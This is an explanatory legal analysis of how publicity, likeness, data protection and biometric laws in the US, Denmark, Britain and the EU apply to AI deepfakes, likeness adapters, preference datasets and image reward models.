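The right of publicity lets people control the commercial use of their identity. In the US, it comes from state law, and most states recognise some version of it. It usually covers a person's name and picture, and often their voice.

The term "right of publicity" dates from a 1953 dispute between two chewing gum companies over photographs of baseball players. A federal appeals court held that a player could sell the exclusive right to use his picture, which made a famous person's likeness something like property.

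In 1902, New York's highest court ruled against a young woman, a private person, whose portrait had appeared in flour advertisements without her consent. The next year, the state legislature banned the use of a living person's name or picture for advertising or trade without written consent.

Both traditions focus on commercial use. California's statute, for example, covers the knowing use of someone's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness on products or in advertising. It exempts news, public affairs, sports broadcasts and political campaigns. A shop needs an actress's consent to print her face on mugs, but a newspaper doesn't need it to report on her. Posting a fake picture of a coworker for free generally isn't commercial use, even if it hurts her.

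This law is hard to apply to likeness adapters. A maker who sells a custom adapter for an actress's face has arguably put her likeness into a product. But most of the adapters on Civitai were free, and their makers earned almost nothing from them. The site had more money, but US law generally shields websites from liability for what their users post. That shield has an exception for intellectual property, and federal appeals courts disagree about whether the exception covers state rights of publicity.

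Private persons also have less to gain from suing. Damages often depend on an identity's market value, which a film star can show with her endorsement fees. California guarantees at least $750, which pays for very little of a lawyer's time, though the winner can also recover legal fees. Indiana's statute protects only people whose identity has commercial value.

Private people can still get compensation when a company uses many people's likenesses at once. Facebook agreed to a $20 million settlement after putting users' names and pictures in advertisements shown to their friends. A person targeted by a single anonymous deepfake can't bring that kind of case.

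### Tennessee's law on digital replicas

Some states have extended these rights to digital replicas used outside advertising. Tennessee's ELVIS Act (the Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security Act), in force since July 2024, makes people liable for making someone's voice or likeness available to the public if they know that the person did not authorise it.

It can also make a person liable for distributing software whose primary purpose or function is to produce a particular, identifiable individual's likeness without authorisation. An adapter for one actress's face fits this description closely, even if every sample picture shows her fully clothed. Under the British tool offence, prosecutors would have to connect the same adapter to sexual images.

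The tool rule probably does not cover a general image generator or an app that undresses whoever is in an uploaded photograph, because neither has the main purpose of depicting one particular person. The rule therefore does little to protect private individuals unless someone has made an adapter specifically to depict them.

Illinois has also amended its publicity law to cover unauthorised digital replicas. California has passed two narrower laws, one on replicas of dead personalities and another on contracts that let a producer replace a performer's work with a replica.

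### The NO FAKES Act

The Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe (NO FAKES) Act, a bill in Congress, would give individuals a national intellectual property right in their voice and visual likeness, whether or not they are famous (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). Music labels with recording contracts would also get some protection, as they do in Tennessee.

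The bill would ban distributing unauthorised deepfakes and offering products or services designed primarily to create them. Making the right federal intellectual property could also settle courts' disagreement over whether websites are shielded from such claims.

The NO FAKES Act would require platforms to remove unauthorised replicas. Those that didn't make a good-faith effort could face penalties of up to $750,000 for each embodiment of an unauthorised work. Shortly before the committee vote, Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) described a broader duty to monitor for AI-generated likenesses as well as remove them on demand.

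The exceptions include parody, news and documentaries. People who think a platform removed their work by mistake could send a counter-notification. The Take It Down Act's removal rules lack this safeguard.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by voice vote on June 18, 2026. It adopted an amendment that limits liability when a deepfake resembles a non-famous person by coincidence. This matters for image generators because a generated face can happen to look like a real person. The amendment also sets out how to register rights in the likeness of someone who died in the ten years before the bill becomes law.

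The Senate Judiciary Committee voted unanimously to advance the NO FAKES Act (McDermott, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*), but Senators Alex Padilla, Ted Cruz, Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt raised concerns, mostly about speech. In July the bill was awaiting consideration by the full Senate (Siler, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Committee Unanimously Advances NO FAKES Act*). Senator Marsha Blackburn, one of its main supporters, wanted to include it in a larger package that would override some state laws on AI and child safety.

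### Denmark's bill

Denmark's proposal would ban sharing AI copies of people, whether or not the use is commercial. Culture minister Zenia Stampe introduced the bill on October 8, 2026, and hoped it would take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). It still needed parliament's approval. An earlier version was planned to take effect on July 1, 2026.

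That earlier version, the culture ministry's *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, would require a person's consent before anyone could make a realistic digital imitation of their physical characteristics available to the public. The protection would cover everyone, including foreigners, and last until 50 years after the year of their death. A separate rule would protect artists' performances.

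"Realistic" means that viewers could confuse the imitation with the real person. A picture of an actor with subtle elf ears might still qualify, but one with neon green skin and pink eyes would not. An imitation clearly labeled as digitally generated would normally fall outside the rule too.

The person depicted could seek compensation without proving that whoever shared the imitation meant to do wrong. However, breaking the general likeness rule would not be a crime, and it would not apply to someone who made an imitation but kept it private. The ministry's main aim was to make shared imitations illegal content, so that people could use the EU's existing procedures to have platforms remove them.

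Some critics accept the aim but object to using copyright law for it. Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del* (2025), a question to the minister in the Danish parliament, cites the copyright scholar Bernt Hugenholtz. It points out that copyright traditionally encourages people to share and exploit creative work through licences and payment, whereas the bill is meant to stop sharing. The ministry's draft does let people agree to transfer the right to use an imitation. This suits an actor who wants to license her face, but could hurt one who signs a broad contract early in her career.

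Other EU countries rely more on criminal law. *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026), from the European Commission's IP Helpdesk, notes that France punishes people who spread AI-generated images or recordings of someone without that person's consent, unless it is obvious or expressly stated that they are artificial. Italy's 2025 AI law also created offences for unlawfully spreading AI-generated content.

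### What the British actors asked for

British performers want a right similar to Denmark's. On November 30, 2026, Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet, Brian Cox and other actors published an open letter asking culture secretary Lisa Nandy to establish "personality rights". These would cover appearance, voice, mannerisms and movement, and protect politicians and the public as well as performers, according to Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026). The performers' union Equity organised the letter and said more than 5,000 of its members had signed. Bryant (2026), in *Cate Blanchett, Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and More Urge UK Government*, puts the total above 6,000.

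The letter overstates the problem when it says "there are no protections in place" against lifelike replicas. Britain already punishes people who make or share sexual deepfakes of adults without consent. Celebrities can also sue over false endorsements, as Rihanna successfully did when a shop sold T-shirts with her picture. But British law has no general right to one's own image, so the actors are correct that the law doesn't cover many clothed, noncommercial replicas.

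The actors also accuse AI companies of "industrial-scale theft of artistic works to train their models", as quoted in The News International's *Why are British actors angry over AI companies?* (2026). That complaint relies on copyright, which generally protects a film or photograph rather than the face in it. A new right against replicas would not by itself give actors control over training.

### The dispute over speech

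Critics fear that a broad likeness right would suppress lawful speech even if it had good exceptions. As with the Take It Down Act, a platform would usually be safer removing a clip it was unsure about. At the NO FAKES Act's maximum penalty, even a 1% chance of liability means an expected cost of $7,500, far more than most clips earn. Amy Bos of NetChoice, a technology industry group, told Roll Call that the bill would encourage platforms to "aggressively over-remove lawful content" and that its counter-notification system was unworkable.

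The penalty would apply only to platforms that didn't make a good-faith effort, which weakens this argument somewhat. A platform could still find it cheaper to remove a doubtful clip than to defend its efforts in court. Other technology companies see less danger, and TikTok and YouTube have both supported the bill.

Supporters reply that a convincing fake also interferes with the speech of the person depicted. Senator Chris Coons, the bill's sponsor, argues that people should decide how others use their voice and likeness, because replicas can make them appear to say things they never said. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA gathered more than 16,000 signatures for the bill. Performers also have a financial reason to support it, since they can lose work to replicas.

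Someone turned a picture from the profile of Denmark's minister, Stampe, into a video in which she appeared to speak. She told B.T. that such a video felt like a violation even if it ended with the word "satire" or appeared on a satirical page. But she wanted satire to remain legal, and said courts would have to decide difficult cases.

Under the exception in the ministry's draft, a video that was clearly satire from the start would probably be legal, however much she disliked it. If the label came only at the end, many viewers might never see it, and her case would be stronger.

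Under the draft's exception, satire loses protection if it is misinformation that seriously endangers other people's rights or essential interests, including their reputation. Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del* records the think tank Justitia's concern that Danish law does not clearly define "misinformation". Effective satire often damages a politician's reputation, so a cautious publisher could have trouble telling what the law allows.

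| Measure | Status | What it restricts | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's publicity statute | In force | Use on products or in advertising | News, public affairs, sports broadcasts, political campaigns |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | In force | Commercial use, unauthorised publication, tools for copying a particular person | News, comment, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody, where the First Amendment protects them |
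| NO FAKES Act | Bill, awaiting the full Senate in July 2026 | Distributing replicas, tools designed primarily to make them | Parody, news, documentaries and others |
| Denmark's proposal | Bill, introduced in October 2026 | Sharing realistic imitations | Satire, parody and social criticism, unless they are seriously harmful misinformation |
| British actors' letter | Demand, November 2026 | Unauthorised AI replicas | Would have to be drafted |

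A law could cover only sexual deepfakes, but performers want a broader right because an unauthorised advertisement or film scene can damage them without any nudity.

### Do likeness laws reach the data?

Likeness laws mostly apply when someone publishes a replica or supplies a tool for making one. A developer who privately trains a reward model on pictures of an actor has done neither.

Publishing a preference dataset is different, because many of its pictures may be realistic AI images of real people. Under the Danish draft, putting one online could count as making imitations available to the public. But a dataset that describes all its pictures as AI-generated probably creates little confusion, so the rule might not apply. This is an inference from the draft, which was not written for preference datasets.

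Data protection law comes closer to covering training data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is in force, and a similar British law cover information about any identifiable living person. A prompt that asks for a named actor therefore contains information about the actor as well as the user who typed it. An AI-made imitation can also be personal data if people can tell whom it depicts, as the Danish ministry notes in its draft. Leaving out the names of users and annotators, as Wu and colleagues did in the Human Preference Datasets, is therefore not enough to put a dataset outside the GDPR.

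A name that counts as personal data can still be legal to keep without the person's consent, because consent is only one legal basis for using personal data. A developer can also rely on a "legitimate interest", such as research or improving a product, if the person's own interests don't outweigh it. The developer would have a much better case for keeping a prompt about a president at a lectern than a sexual request about a private person.

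People can ask an organisation for a copy of the data it holds about them. Equity plans to coordinate such requests from its members on a large scale, according to Digital Watch's *UK actors’ union demands rights as AI uses performers’ likenesses without consent*. The requests could reveal whose data a company holds, which outsiders usually can't find out.

They can also ask for deletion, a route that the law firm Lewis Silkin (2023) suggested performers might try. An organisation can refuse if it needs the data for freedom of expression, or if deletion would seriously impair scientific research. The law also doesn't cover purely personal activities, so it may not apply to someone who makes an adapter of a coworker at home and never shares it.

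Americans have weaker protection. California's general privacy law lets people delete information a business collected *from* them, which doesn't help when a stranger typed their name or uploaded their photograph.

### Biometric law

Illinois has the best-known US law on face data, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. Companies must give written notice and get a written release before collecting a scan of someone's face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation, or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one.

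The Act excludes photographs themselves, so a preference dataset that contains only pictures, prompts and votes probably isn't covered. But courts have allowed claims over face measurements taken from photographs, so a face-recognition reward such as the one in *ID-Aligner* is a more likely target than PickScore.

Such cases are hard to win. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that the Act did not cover numerical face signatures that could not identify anyone. Earlier, a federal judge rejected claims against Microsoft and Amazon over a research dataset of annotated faces because the relevant conduct had not happened primarily in Illinois.

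The Act can also apply to companies trying to protect people. A developer that scans every picture in a dataset to remove public figures may have to collect face geometry from everyone else in it, usually without any way to ask their permission.

### The claim over Grok's training data

A class action filed in 2026 alleges that xAI trained Grok on abuse images. The claim is pending and doesn't establish what was in the training data.

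The law applies much more clearly to training data that contains child sexual abuse material. Knowingly possessing such material is a federal crime in the United States, whether or not a model can reproduce it. A claim could therefore rest on the data alone, even if no generated image resembles the victim.

A company's knowledge may be hard to prove, because companies collect web pictures automatically and in enormous numbers. If the company has kept its training data, a court could order it to check for known files by their hashes, a method LAION has used.

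Even if the plaintiffs won, it would do little to help an actress whose ordinary publicity photographs are in a training set, because those photographs are legal to possess.

### Getting a person out of a dataset or reward model

Suppose a living actress in France learns that a public preference dataset contains 40 prompts with her name, along with the pictures and votes. If the GDPR applies to the dataset's owner, she can ask for those records to be deleted. The owner could invoke the research exemption, but losing 40 prompts out of tens of thousands would do little harm to a study. Her request would have a good chance, especially for sexual prompts.

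Finding every record would be harder, because a search for her name would miss pictures of her that don't name her. The owner would also have to take reasonable steps to tell others that she wanted the data deleted, but the law might not cover some of the copies people had already downloaded.

A reward model's weights combine the effects of hundreds of thousands of choices between images, so there is no separate record of any one person to delete. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said in a 2024 opinion that AI models trained on personal data are not automatically anonymous. Regulators must judge each case by how likely it is that someone could identify people from the model or extract their data. The board also said regulators could order the deletion of a model trained on unlawfully processed data.

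The actress could test whether the reward model connects her name with her face by comparing its scores for portraits of her with and without her name in the prompt. But a clear connection might not come from the preference data. Many reward models were fine-tuned from CLIP, which had already learned from captioned web pictures, so retraining without her 40 prompts could leave the connection in place.

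US regulators have also forced companies to delete models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission required the photo storage company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models it had built from users' photographs, after accusing it of misleading those users. But that settlement with the government gives individuals no right to demand that a model be deleted. No court or regulator appears to have ordered a developer to remove one person's influence from an image reward model.

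A private person in the EU has the same deletion rights as the actress but would find them harder to use. If a prompt asks for "Anna Miller", a woman with that name can't easily show that the user meant her. An uploaded photograph of her would settle who was meant, but she would first have to learn that a stranger had uploaded it.
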